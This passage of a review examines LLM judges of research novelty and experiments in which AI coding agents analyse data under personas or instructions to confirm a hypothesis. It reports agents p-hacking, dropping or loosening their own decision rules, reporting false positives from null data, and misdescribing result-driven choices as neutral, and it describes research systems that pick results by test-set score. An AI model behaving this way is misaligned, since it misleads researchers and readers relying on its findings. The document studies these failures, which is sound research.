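The two experts agreed in only 60% of cases, so they are an imperfect standard, but both leaned the opposite way from the two LLMs. They found many of GPT-5.5's questions narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. This seems to conflict with the expert ratings of 2024, which put AI ideas ahead on novelty. However, the human questions were much stronger here because they came from highly cited papers rather than being written in an afternoon.

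Automatic measures of how similar two texts are in meaning would not have detected how narrow the AI questions were. By two such measures, the authors' questions were on average closer to the background papers than the AI questions were. Duplicate filters and *HindSight*'s matching both depend on such measures.

SoundnessBench tests LLM judges on experimental design instead of novelty. Ho and colleagues assembled 1,099 proposals for it, and the original reviewers had rated 641 of them as sound and 458 as unsound. A judge that approved every proposal would be right 58% of the time, so accuracy alone would make the optimism bias that Kong and colleagues describe look like moderate skill. Tests of LLM judges therefore have to report how many unsound proposals the judges approve.

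### Changing the verdict by changing the prompt

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that LLM judges often lack even a steady bias, which would at least make them predictable. Sternlicht and colleagues selected accepted ICLR 2026 submissions that reviewers praised as original and rejected ones whose originality reviewers disputed. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate ideas without access to the literature, and assumed that these were less novel than the best human ideas. A computer science professor who compared 30 pairs blind chose the human idea every time.

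Six LLMs then judged the ideas. When they had to say whether a single human-written idea was novel, their macro-F1 scores ranged from 61 to 81, compared with about 50 for guessing. These scores are much better than those in RINoBench, but the ideas here came from opposite ends of the range and the LLMs had only two answers to choose from.

GPT-5.4's verdicts on novelty changed with the wording of the prompt. One prompt stated that reviewers at a top conference had found one of two ideas novel and the other not. Another didn't mention reviewers and asked which idea was novel. When one idea was human and the other AI-generated, the two prompts produced different verdicts on 56% of pairs, and accuracy differed by 53 percentage points. Each verdict pooled six separate answers, so ordinary randomness doesn't explain the difference. The inconsistency is a problem whether or not the assumption about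 AI ideas holds, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

The usual remedies did little to improve accuracy. More reasoning changed it by at most 7 points and sometimes lowered it. Providing related papers helped some of the models acting as judges but not others. Two systems built to check novelty scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest ordinary prompt and cost up to 32 times as much.

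This instability also lets developers reach a conclusion they chose in advance. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared a stronger and a weaker idea generator, changing only the prompt moved the stronger one's share of wins by up to 29 points. A developer who tries several reasonable prompts and keeps the one that makes the new system look best is p-hacking with prompts instead of statistical tests. She may do this innocently, as in Gelman and Loken's forking paths, by revising the prompt until the verdicts "make sense". Fixing the prompt before generating any ideas would prevent this, but the fixed prompt could still be a bad one.

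### A good reason for the wrong score

Checking an LLM's novelty score directly means searching the literature again, so people will usually read the LLM's reasons instead. In RINoBench, nearly every reason was true and a human reviewer had often made the same point, so a reader would probably trust the scores, even though they were no better than guesses.

True reasons are uninformative here because almost every idea resembles earlier work in some respects and differs from it in others, so a judge can find true points for either verdict. Sternlicht and colleagues give two examples in which a judge changed a correct verdict to a wrong one after seeing related papers. In the first, the judge had called a combination of two concepts novel, then read a paper on each and dismissed it as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". In the second, it had called an idea "a broad composition of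 known components", then read related papers and decided that the overall synthesis was new. The judge's explanations before and after reading the papers would each sound reasonable on their own.

Someone reading the judge's reasons is in much the same position as a reader with the clever arguer's sheet. She can learn from the reasons only if she knows whether the judge would have written something different about a less novel idea. The models may have collected good reasons and weighed them badly, since the benchmarks don't show that they settled on a score first and then looked for support. The result is the same in either case for someone relying on the score.

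The errors also affect the proposals themselves, because many generators use an LLM judge to decide which ideas to keep. Ideas that are easy to praise survive, whether or not they are new. Asking the judge narrower questions may help. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which question was less obvious, it preferred GPT-5.5's to the authors' in 82% of cases. But when they asked how closely each question was tied to one background paper, on a scale from 0 to 3, it gave GPT-5.5's questions 1.35 and the authors' 0.47.

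## Experiments with AI analysts told what to find

Rewording a prompt can reverse an LLM judge's verdict on an idea. An agent that analyses data has many more ways to reach a desired answer than a judge that only reads, because it also decides what to measure, which cases to include and which result to report. In 2026, several teams gave agents a dataset and a question, told some of them what to believe or what to find, and compared the answers. The instructions ranged from a paragraph of political opinion to open encouragement to p-hack.

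Much of this work copies an earlier experiment with human researchers, in which Nate Breznau and colleagues gave 73 research teams the same international survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), George Borjas and Breznau found that teams that opposed immigration tended to find that it erodes support, while teams that favoured it tended to find the opposite.

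### A stated belief

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether AI agents would split in the same way. They chose four questions on which human researchers disagree:

- Does immigration affect support for the welfare state? (About 152,000 survey respondents.)
- Does coffee affect health? (A US national health survey.)
- Does social media affect teenagers' mental health? (About 51,000 US high school students.)
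- Does the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affect body mass index? (5,912 volunteers.)

For each question, the researchers wrote two opposed personas, which were short paragraphs describing who the agent was and what it believed. On immigration and coffee, one persona was in favour and the other against. On social media and gut bacteria, one believed in the effect and the other doubted it. The anti-immigration persona was a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and worried about the cost to welfare systems. All the personas included an instruction to analyse the data "rigorously", and none included an instruction to p-hack or to report a particular result.

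Each agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. It ran ten rounds of ten analyses, reviewing all its earlier results before planning the next round, then picked one of the 100 analyses as its main finding. Twenty agents per persona on each question produced 160 reports.

On immigration, the AI agents disagreed in the same direction as the human researchers. Both groups estimated how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The pro-immigration agents' estimates were on average 2.0 percentage points higher than the anti-immigration agents' estimates, compared with a gap of 2.8 points between the two camps of human researchers. The agents reproduced 72% of the human gap, though this is a ratio of two noisy averages, and the human average comes from only 42 teams. On the other three questions, the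 direction of the gaps also matched the agents' personas. Pro-coffee agents found more benefit from coffee, and believers found larger effects than sceptics.

The larger difference was that the agents' opposing answers looked much more conclusive than the human researchers' did. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is statistically significant. The two camps' average z-statistics differed by 0.6 among the human researchers and, according to Miao and colleagues, by 5.7 among the agents. Gunsilius and colleagues measured the published chart and got 4.2 for the agents, which is still far larger than the human gap.

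Miao and colleagues then ran the immigration question on null data, shuffling the immigration figures among roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year to break any real link with attitudes to welfare. The gap between the personas shrank to 0.8 points but did not disappear (p = 0.000001). Shuffling so few units leaves accidental patterns, which can be positive or negative depending on the immigration measure and the countries an analyst uses. Both personas had the same shuffled data, so the gap had to come from what the agents did with it.

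These prompts applied more pressure than a passing remark from a user would. The immigration personas included instructions for the agent to approach the analysis from its perspective and to trust its own judgement about which findings were most credible and important. Every round then opened with an instruction to recall that perspective. An agent that took these instructions seriously could reasonably conclude that its views were supposed to influence the analysis.

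### How the belief reached the result

Human studies of this kind usually record only the final analysis. Miao and colleagues had all 100 analyses from each agent, so they could see when the results diverged. In the first round, agents with opposed personas got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap then widened each round because the agents tried different kinds of analysis. It widened again at the end, when each agent picked a main finding that suited its persona better than its average analysis in round ten did. The choice of analyses and the choice of main finding both contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

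The agents' notes illustrate how exploration went wrong. Two agents ran similar simple regressions and found slightly lower support for welfare in places with more immigration. The anti-immigration agent recorded this as a consistent negative effect. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds", meaning that countries with many immigrants may differ from others in ways that also affect attitudes. It decided to add country fixed effects, which remove stable differences between countries and leave only changes over time.

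That objection is sound, and the anti-immigration agent should have raised it too. The remedy, country fixed effects, did not favour the pro-immigration side, since it made a positive estimate somewhat less likely across the thousands of analyses that Miao and colleagues collected. So the pro-immigration agent probably did not know what result the remedy would produce. It treated the unwelcome result as a problem to solve, while the anti-immigration agent treated the same result as a finding. This resembles the complaint in the LessWrong discussion of the bottom line that people stop checking too early when they like the answer. These agents could not stop early, since each had to run 100 analyses, but they could choose which results to question.

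Other choices did favour one side. An analyst can measure immigration as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or as a flow (the number arriving over a period). With other choices held equal, using stocks cut the odds of a positive estimate to about a ninth, while using flows multiplied them by about five. The pro-immigration agents' odds of using flows were 2.2 times those of the anti-immigration agents, and the pro-immigration agents used stocks less. Across all the choices Miao and colleagues coded, the more a choice tended to produce positive estimates, the more the pro-immigration agents favoured it (correlation 0.72).

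On this question, an agent could find support for either side by selecting among typical analyses, with little need for further exploration. After adding a neutral persona and keeping only analyses that passed review, Miao and colleagues had 4,392 analyses, of which 71% had a negative estimate and 29% a positive one. An agent with 100 typical analyses would therefore have about 71 negative estimates and 29 positive ones to choose from.

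### What reviewers could see

A reviewing agent running GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, passed 137 of the 160 opposed reports (86%), and its pass rates did not differ significantly between personas. The gaps above come only from reports that passed. People with doctoral-level training in statistics also judged 40 of the analyses, three to each, without knowing that an AI had produced them. Thirty-one of the 40 received a pass from a majority of their reviewers.

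This is good evidence that a reader can't spot the bias in a single report, but weaker evidence that the analyses were sound. The human reviewers agreed with each other only modestly. The AI reviewer matched their majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, whereas a reviewer that passed everything would have matched on 31. The standard was also lenient, since an analysis passed if a competent researcher could defend it as one reasonable approach. Another agent had also repaired errors in the code before the review.

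The reviewers, like readers of a paper, saw a summary of only one analysis. They could judge whether using flows was defensible, which it was, but they could not see the other 99 analyses or ask why the agent had preferred this one. Each set of 100 analyses took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so someone who disliked one agent's answer could cheaply run another. Miao and colleagues propose measuring how unusual a reported result is compared with the results of all the analyses that agents might have run.

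### From a hint to a request for p-hacking

Samuel Asher, Janet Malzahn and colleagues applied more direct pressure in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026). They had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex analyse data from four published studies that had found no effect, in 640 separate runs. Some runs had neutral instructions and others pushed for a significant result. According to Miao and colleagues' summary, ordinary instructions and hints about the desired direction moved the estimates only modestly, but explicit prompting could get the agents to inflate them.

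The prompt that worked best presented the search as "uncertainty reporting", a responsible way to tell readers how large the effect might plausibly be, and did not mention p-hacking. Reporting uncertainty is good practice when it covers both ends of the range. An analyst who searches only for the largest defensible estimate and presents it as the result is doing the same search as in ordinary p-hacking. The agents therefore seem to have resisted partly because they recognised the wording of a disreputable request. A researcher who sincerely believes she is exploring the upper end of the range would use much the same words as one who wants to cheat.

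Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, compared several levels of pressure in one experiment. Their agents ran on four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, and tested three hypotheses:

- Football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin.
- AI assistance makes programmers slower, using data from a randomised trial.
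- People who watch more television news have a tighter link between their ideology and their positions on policy.

Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity each agent had to estimate, so that agents could not disagree by measuring different things. They then varied the instructions in five steps. In the first three, they told the agent that the hypothesis was implausible, said nothing about its plausibility, or told the agent that it was plausible. In the two strongest versions, they asked the agent to look for supporting analyses within conventional practice, or openly encouraged it to explore as a p-hacker would. The experiment included nearly 5,000 runs.

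Calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference to how often the agents declared it supported, but asking them to look for support made a large difference. Between the most sceptical instructions and the most encouraging, the share of supportive verdicts rose by 34 percentage points on the television question and by 66 on the programming trial. The programming trial, which had the largest shift, was a randomised experiment with a fixed quantity to estimate, so randomisation and a fixed quantity are not enough protection when the analyst is trying to reach a particular verdict.

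An AI auditor running Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked every run. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs in the three milder conditions, 53% when agents were told to look for support, and 57% when they were encouraged to p-hack. For agents that also ran on Sonnet 4.5, the rejection rates were 3% to 8% in the milder conditions and 41% and 48% in the other two. When Bertran and colleagues removed the rejected runs, the gap in verdicts narrowed but did not close.

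This auditor noticed much more than the reviewers in the persona experiment, who passed both sides about equally often. One reason is that the behaviour was cruder, since some of the agents it audited had instructions to look for support. The auditor also read the whole log of each run, including the code and the discarded results, while those reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen analysis. It is fairly easy to recognise in a log when an agent tries twelve models and reports the one that worked.

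### An instruction to confirm

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, returned to the immigration question with newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. They separated each agent's estimates from its verdict on the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. Each agent did the whole project 20 times under each set of instructions. It had to write a plan without running any analyses, carry out the plan, and then declare that the data supported the hypothesis, did not support it, or could not test it.

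One set of instructions added only a belief, telling the agent that it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. Average estimates barely changed for either agent. Supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, differences that could easily be due to chance.

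Another set told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that "most closely align with the hypothesis". The outcomes were:

| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, told to confirm | Codex, neutral | Codex, told to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates that were significantly negative | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs that declared support | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

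The share of Claude Code's verdicts that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, while the share of its estimates that clearly favoured the hypothesis rose by only seven percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. Anyone who checked only the agent's coefficients would have concluded that the instruction had almost no effect.

The agent's methods did change, however. It used ordinary linear regression in 22% of its models instead of 60%, and it controlled for the type of welfare system in 25% instead of 65%. These changes did not produce clearly different estimates. Either the agent was not searching very effectively, or the data contained few strong negative results.

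Codex's results are harder to interpret. Its share of significantly positive estimates fell from 15.8% to 5.0%, which Alizadeh and colleagues take as a sign that the instruction did not steer its choice of analyses. But positive estimates count against the hypothesis, so a search for support could also have lowered their share. Codex may have followed the instruction a little in its analyses and hardly at all in its verdicts.

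### How a missing rule helped

A decision rule states in advance what results would count as support. One of Claude Code's plans under neutral instructions required at least four of six coefficients to be negative and statistically significant. If all six were negative but only two were significant, the agent would have to report a lack of support. Without the rule, it could truthfully write that every estimate points in the predicted direction and call that support. Claude Code's results were easy to present this way, because under neutral instructions about three-quarters of its estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and most of the rest were negative.

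Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts to agents leaving out the rule. Claude Code included an explicit rule in 11 of 20 plans under neutral instructions and in 8 of 20 when told to confirm. Among the runs without a rule, 2 of 9 declared support under neutral instructions, compared with at least 10 of 12 when told to confirm.

These counts show that missing rules made the new verdicts easier to write, but the missing rules can't explain most of the change. If leaving out the rule had been the only difference, and agents without one had still declared support in 2 cases out of 9, about 3 of the 20 runs would have declared support. In fact 18 did, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have been among them, whereas none of the 11 runs with a rule declared support under neutral instructions.

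The agents seem to have neglected many of the rules they wrote. Only 2 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, down from 10. In three runs the agent visibly loosened its standard. One added a new rule after seeing the results and declared support because 16 of 18 main effects were in the expected direction. Another got a non-significant result from the test its plan required and switched to a more generous count. A third relied on an estimate with p = 0.10. Writing a rule in advance therefore protects the verdict only if someone checks that the verdict follows from the rule.

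Claude Code was doing what the user had asked, so its behaviour was not deceptive in the way a secret change of standards would be. But the same prompt also included the rule "Do not tune results", and the two agents may have differed mainly in which of these conflicting instructions they gave more weight. Human analysts are also an imperfect standard, since in the original experiment with 73 teams, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. Nobody told those teams to confirm a hypothesis, so it is unclear how many would have complied.

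### Checking other people's results

A companion benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, tests whether coding agents can tell which published social science findings are reproducible. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that with a confirmatory prompt, Codex's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 74.1% on reproducible tasks but fell from 90% to 60% on non-reproducible ones.

With the confirmatory prompt, Codex would approve more findings, but each approval would be much weaker evidence that a finding is reproducible. Suppose half of the findings are sound, and whenever Codex missed a non-reproducible finding, it declared the finding reproducible. Its approval would then be right about 86% of the time with the ordinary prompt and about 65% of the time with the confirmatory prompt. Someone who tried the confirmatory prompt only on sound papers would miss this difference and think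 the prompt an improvement.

The drop from 90% to 60% could involve very few tasks, perhaps three out of ten, so its exact size is uncertain. Vaughan also says the agent in the immigration experiment kept its statistical analysis and changed only which results it reported, which is true of its average estimates but not of its methods. Codex's results barely changed when it was told to confirm the immigration hypothesis but changed a good deal on the benchmark. Resistance on one task therefore does not guarantee resistance on another, even for the same company's agent.

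### Why a belief worked in one experiment and not in another

The persona experiment and the later immigration study seem to contradict each other. Both used the same survey programme and the same question, but a stated belief produced opposite conclusions in one and almost nothing in the other. In November 2026, Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the persona experiment on immigration with its original prompts and three different models. These are the results on belief so far:

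| Experiment | Models | What the agent had to do | Effect of a stated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, two Qwen3 models | Estimate a fixed quantity | Modest |
| Miao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Run 100 analyses and pick one | Large |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Write a plan, then follow it | None detectable |
| Gunsilius and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Run 100 analyses and pick one | Large |
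| Gunsilius and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6-Luna | Run 100 analyses and pick one | None in the persona's direction |

The retest is the best evidence that the choice of model matters, because the task and prompts stayed the same. With Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one, which is close to the original result. With Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant effect in its persona's direction. The small remaining gaps in z-statistics, 0.4 and 0.2, were in the opposite direction.

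Gunsilius and colleagues also found that the data file released with the original study assigned some respondents to the wrong country. They rebuilt the file, and Sonnet 4.6 gave similar results on both versions, so the faulty file does not explain the original finding. They suspect the error arose when the files were prepared for release and did not affect the published analysis.

Differences between model generations don't fully explain how steerable agents are, though. Sonnet 4.5 is older than Sonnet 4.6, yet Bertran and colleagues found that a stated belief had only a modest effect on the group of models that included Sonnet 4.5. Something about the task or the prompts must also have mattered.

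The tasks gave agents very different amounts of freedom to select results. Miao and colleagues told their agents to vary the outcome, sample, controls and method, then choose one headline result from 100. Alizadeh and colleagues required their agents to plan before any analysis, cover all six survey questions on welfare, and not tune the results, so an agent with a strong political persona had little opportunity to act on it. However, flexibility in what to measure can't be the whole explanation, because a similar gap appeared when Miao and colleagues had every agent estimate the same quantity.

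The two studies also measured different things. Miao and colleagues compared the one analysis that each agent chose to report, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, which would hide any bias in choosing among them. The agents' verdicts could still reveal that bias, and Claude Code's moved slightly in the expected direction, from 2 supportive runs to 5. Alizadeh and colleagues also compared an anti-immigration agent with one that had no stated belief, whereas Miao and colleagues compared agents with opposing beliefs. If each belief shifts the results by the same amount in opposite directions, the gap between opposing agents is twice as large as the gap between one of them and an agent with no stated belief.

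Finally, the prompts differed in how strongly they pushed a view. Alizadeh and colleagues stated their anti-immigration scientist's belief once, at the start. Miao and colleagues gave their personas a reminder in every round, while Bertran and colleagues only called a hypothesis plausible or implausible.

All three explanations are probably partly right. Sonnet 4.6 responded to a belief when the prompt kept repeating it and the task ended in a free choice, but newer models didn't, even under those conditions. The most useful experiment still to be done is to run Sonnet 4.6 on the task with a written plan. If the gap disappeared, it would be worth requiring a plan even for agents that are easy to steer.

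### What the newer models may have learned

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the truth from her willingness to base her conclusions only on the evidence. Improvement in either could explain the retest results. Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna may have disregarded their personas, or they may have been more careful about uncertainty, for example by accounting for thousands of respondents from one country sharing a single level of immigration. A more careful agent would find fewer significant results, and so would have fewer to choose from, regardless of what it believed.

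Another test by Gunsilius and colleagues supports the first explanation, at least for GPT-6-Luna. They wrote a request as a researcher whose team works with groups that want more open immigration. The researcher was preparing a brief and asked the agent to lead with its most compelling finding. GPT-6-Luna reported that support for helping the unemployed was lower in countries with more immigrants (p = 0.012), the opposite of what this client would have wanted. It led with the same significant result in 13 of 20 repeats, and in 11 of 20 when the client's politics were reversed.

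The AI analyst had chosen that result because it was the clearest of the six it tried, so it was still selecting results, though without favoring a direction. The retest covers only one question, so nobody knows whether newer models would also ignore a persona on coffee, social media or gut bacteria, where Miao and colleagues found gaps with Sonnet 4.6.

A model that hardly reacts to being assigned a belief may still follow an instruction to find a particular result. Claude Opus 4.7 hardly reacted when told what it believed about immigration, but it declared support in 18 of 20 runs when told to look for it. Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna have passed the belief test, which is the easier of the two, but Gunsilius and colleagues did not repeat the instruction test.

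## Experiments with AI analysts asked only for a strong finding

A researcher who gives an AI agent a dataset may have no particular result in mind and just want something worth writing up. Gunsilius and colleagues tested how agents respond to such a request when the data contain nothing to find.

### A trial of a programme that did nothing

The researchers simulated 100 randomised trials of an imaginary employment-support programme. Each trial had 2,000 participants at four sites, and half of those at each site were randomly assigned to the programme. The data covered nine outcomes, such as employment, earnings, debt and psychological distress, after six and twelve months. The programme had no effect on any of them.

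The agents were asked for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the research team's next study. They had to use a standard regression, but they could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the participants to include and the control variables. They also had to explain their choice and discuss the alternatives.

A single planned test would give a false positive 5% of the time. The four agents did this:

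| Agent | Main finding was significant | Of these, opening gave no concrete reason for doubt | Significant with no such warning, as a share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 (98%) | 85% | 83% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 (88%) | 70% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 (74%) | 31% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 (54%) | 35% | 19% |

The last column is the product of the previous two. To check for warnings, an LLM read the first 800 characters of each report with the statistics hidden. Calling the finding exploratory was not enough to count as a reason for doubt.

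The high rates are unsurprising given how many tests the agents ran. Nine outcomes at two dates allow 18 tests, before any choice of participants or controls. In the reports with significant findings, the median number of tests the agent reported running was 90 for GPT-6-Luna and between 312 and 378 for the others. With hundreds of tests, at least one result will almost always be significant, so when Opus 5.5 chose a non-significant main finding, it had probably passed over significant ones.

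The models also differed in how often they opened a significant report by stating that the finding failed, for example because it did not survive a correction for multiple tests. Sonnet 5.5 did this in 65% of its significant reports, Opus 5.5 in 54%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 18% and GPT-6-Luna in 1%. The rates at which agents chose a false positive, 54% to 98%, are therefore higher than the rates at which they would have misled a careful reader.

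Simulated data can be tidier than real data, so Gunsilius and colleagues also gave GPT-6-Luna data from three published studies: a workplace wellness programme, a financial information video for mothers, and a survey on ethical shopping. In the first two, they shuffled the records of who had received the treatment, and in the third they invented a treatment that nobody had received. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 99 of 102 datasets.

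### Choosing an analysis of the minimum wage

For a real question, the agents analysed data from a 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992, while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. Card and Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the change. The agents had to use a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in New Jersey with the change in Pennsylvania, and report the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses they could justify.

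GPT-6-Luna reported that the higher minimum wage had added about 3.0 employees per restaurant (p = 0.025). It counted full-time-equivalent staff, excluding managers, and adjusted for restaurant chain. Card and Krueger's main analysis was similar, but it included managers and found an increase of 2.3 (p = 0.055).

The next step was to find out whether GPT-6-Luna would have chosen this analysis if the result had looked worse:

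1. The researchers drew random samples of 150 restaurants from the 410.
2. They ran the agent's finished code on each sample and called the sample favourable if the p-value was at least as low as the original one.
3. They gave about 3,000 of these samples to fresh copies of the agent, with the original request, and recorded how often it chose the same analysis again.

If the results had no influence on the choice, the agent would choose the analysis equally often in favourable and unfavourable samples. They repeated the test with three stronger models, each starting from its own original analysis:

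| Agent | Chose the same analysis in favourable samples | In unfavourable samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 23.4% | 12.7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.2% | 90.4% |

The GPT models were about twice as likely to choose their analysis when it looked good as when it did not. Gunsilius and colleagues use the same comparison to correct the reported p-value.

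How GPT-6-Luna agents measured employment and whether they adjusted for the restaurant chain contributed most to making their results significant. They could measure employment as total headcount, full-time staff only, or full-time equivalents with or without managers. The researchers tested the effect of each choice by changing it in the agent's final analysis and rerunning the code. The agents chose each option at least twice as often when it gave the lowest p-value than when it did not, and they chose one option 12.6 times as often.

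However, the AI analysts chose full-time equivalents without managers 39% of the time even when another measure gave a more significant result, so they were not simply minimising the p-value, and this measure was probably their default. All of these options are reasonable, and a reviewing model found a major error in only 1.5% of the analyses. As in the persona experiment, checking each analysis for soundness would not reveal the selection.

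The agent's account of its work can be misleading too. In its log for the immigration brief described earlier, GPT-6-Luna called the regressions after its first one a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". But when the researchers gave it random sets of 16 countries from the 46, it chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable sets and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones.

### Why Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved differently

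Sonnet 5.5 showed no sign of selecting results in the minimum-wage task, but it reported false positives in 74 of 100 simulated trials. In 97% of its minimum-wage runs, it openly declined to lead with the most statistically compelling result. GPT-6-Luna did so in 3 of 3,000 runs and GPT-6.1-Sol in none. On the full data, Sonnet 5.5 explained that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It did look at about 30 results, but they did not seem to affect its choice.

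Sonnet 5.5 might also have recognised the data and copied the famous analysis, since it named Card and Krueger in 19% of its runs. When the researchers disguised the variable names, scales and dates, it named them in only 11%, but it still chose its analysis about equally often in favourable and unfavourable samples (77.7% and 77.2%). Recognition therefore seems unlikely to be the main reason for its choice, although a model can recognise a dataset without mentioning it.

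The wording of the request may matter more. Asking for the "most statistically compelling" result nearly describes p-hacking, while asking for a "compelling, defensible finding" sounds like ordinary advice. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues similarly found that their agents complied most readily with a request for p-hacking presented as uncertainty reporting.

The minimum-wage question also has an obvious default, because it concerns one outcome and economists have a standard way to study it. The simulated trial had nine outcomes and no main one, so an agent had to choose which finding to lead with, and statistical significance was the easiest basis for choosing. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

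### Why the agents' own corrections fail

The agents often noticed that they had run many tests and tried to correct for it. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, and the Holm correction is slightly less strict. In the simulated trials, GPT-6.1-Sol and Sonnet 5.5 applied some correction to all their significant findings, Opus 5.5 to 96% and GPT-6-Luna to 58%.

These corrections are reliable only if the list of tests is fixed in advance and includes every analysis the agent might have reported. The agents counted only the tests they ran, and that number depended on the data. On the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On the samples of 150 restaurants, its count ranged from 6 to 194. A count of 6 would have raised the p-value of 0.027 only to 0.16, while a count of 38 or more would have raised it to 1.

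The list of 26 was also incomplete, since 25% to 36% of GPT-6.1-Sol's later runs chose an analysis not on it. This is Gelman and Loken's problem of forking paths. Gunsilius and colleagues called the list "both too short to be valid and long enough to erase the finding".

Corrections can also remove real effects, and agents apply them inconsistently. In 49 simulated trials in which the programme did raise employment, GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis every time. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 of the trials and made no correction in the other nine. Only 30 of the 49 findings were still significant in its reports. It discarded some findings whose p-values were similar to those of findings that stayed significant because it had not corrected them.

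Even when an agent corrected its p-value, it never returned the corrected value as its headline finding. The corrected value appeared in the opening of only 7% of significant reports by GPT-6-Luna and Sonnet 5.5, 10% by Opus 5.5 and 25% by GPT-6.1-Sol. Sonnet 5.5's reports often include a clear written warning, but a program that collects the headline p-values from thousands of runs will miss it and record many discoveries.

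### What ordinary requests look like

Anyone who asks for a compelling finding is arguably asking for selection. The agents were told to explore and had to put one finding first, and a human research assistant might well have chosen the largest effect too. Exploring was also appropriate, since the stated purpose was to motivate another study. But the agents should not have reported the p-value as if they had planned the test.

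The objection limits what the 54% to 98% figures mean. All four agents received the same request, so the simulation can't show how much the word "compelling" contributed. Giving them the same data and asking only what the programme had changed would provide a comparison. If the user specified one outcome and one analysis, the false-positive rate should return to about 5%.

There is little evidence on how researchers usually word their requests. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026 and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents. These figures don't show what they asked the agents to do. Gunsilius and colleagues argue that people rarely specify an analysis completely, which seems right, since an agent is most useful when it can make some of the decisions. But many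 users will at least name a hypothesis. When Alizadeh and colleagues did so in neutral terms, their agents seldom reported that the hypothesis was supported. The simulation is best read as a warning about open-ended requests on data with many outcomes.

### Systems that choose by test score

Some systems select results automatically, whatever the user asks for. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for hidden faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out whole machine learning projects. The researchers invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a secret rule, so that no model could have seen the answer during training.

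Machine learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit a model on the training set, choose between versions on the validation set, and use the test set only once, at the end, so that it works like fresh data. If a system picks the version with the best test score, that score is partly due to luck.

To see whether the systems used test scores to choose among experiments, Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects. The candidates in each project ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test sets. The researchers then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have kept making the same choices.

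| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A candidate that does well in validation and badly on the test looks overfitted, and a sensible person might also hesitate to choose it. But the part of the system that chooses should never have seen the test scores. Showing it those scores is a design fault, and fixing it does not require a more honest model.

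The other faults showed both bias and carelessness. When Luo and colleagues listed the best known score for each of 20 datasets, The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its picks from the easiest of five groups of datasets, compared with 18% when they left the scores out. Agent Laboratory mostly picked the first four datasets on the list, regardless of difficulty. Neither system trained on the test data or favoured whichever of two accuracy measures made its results look better.

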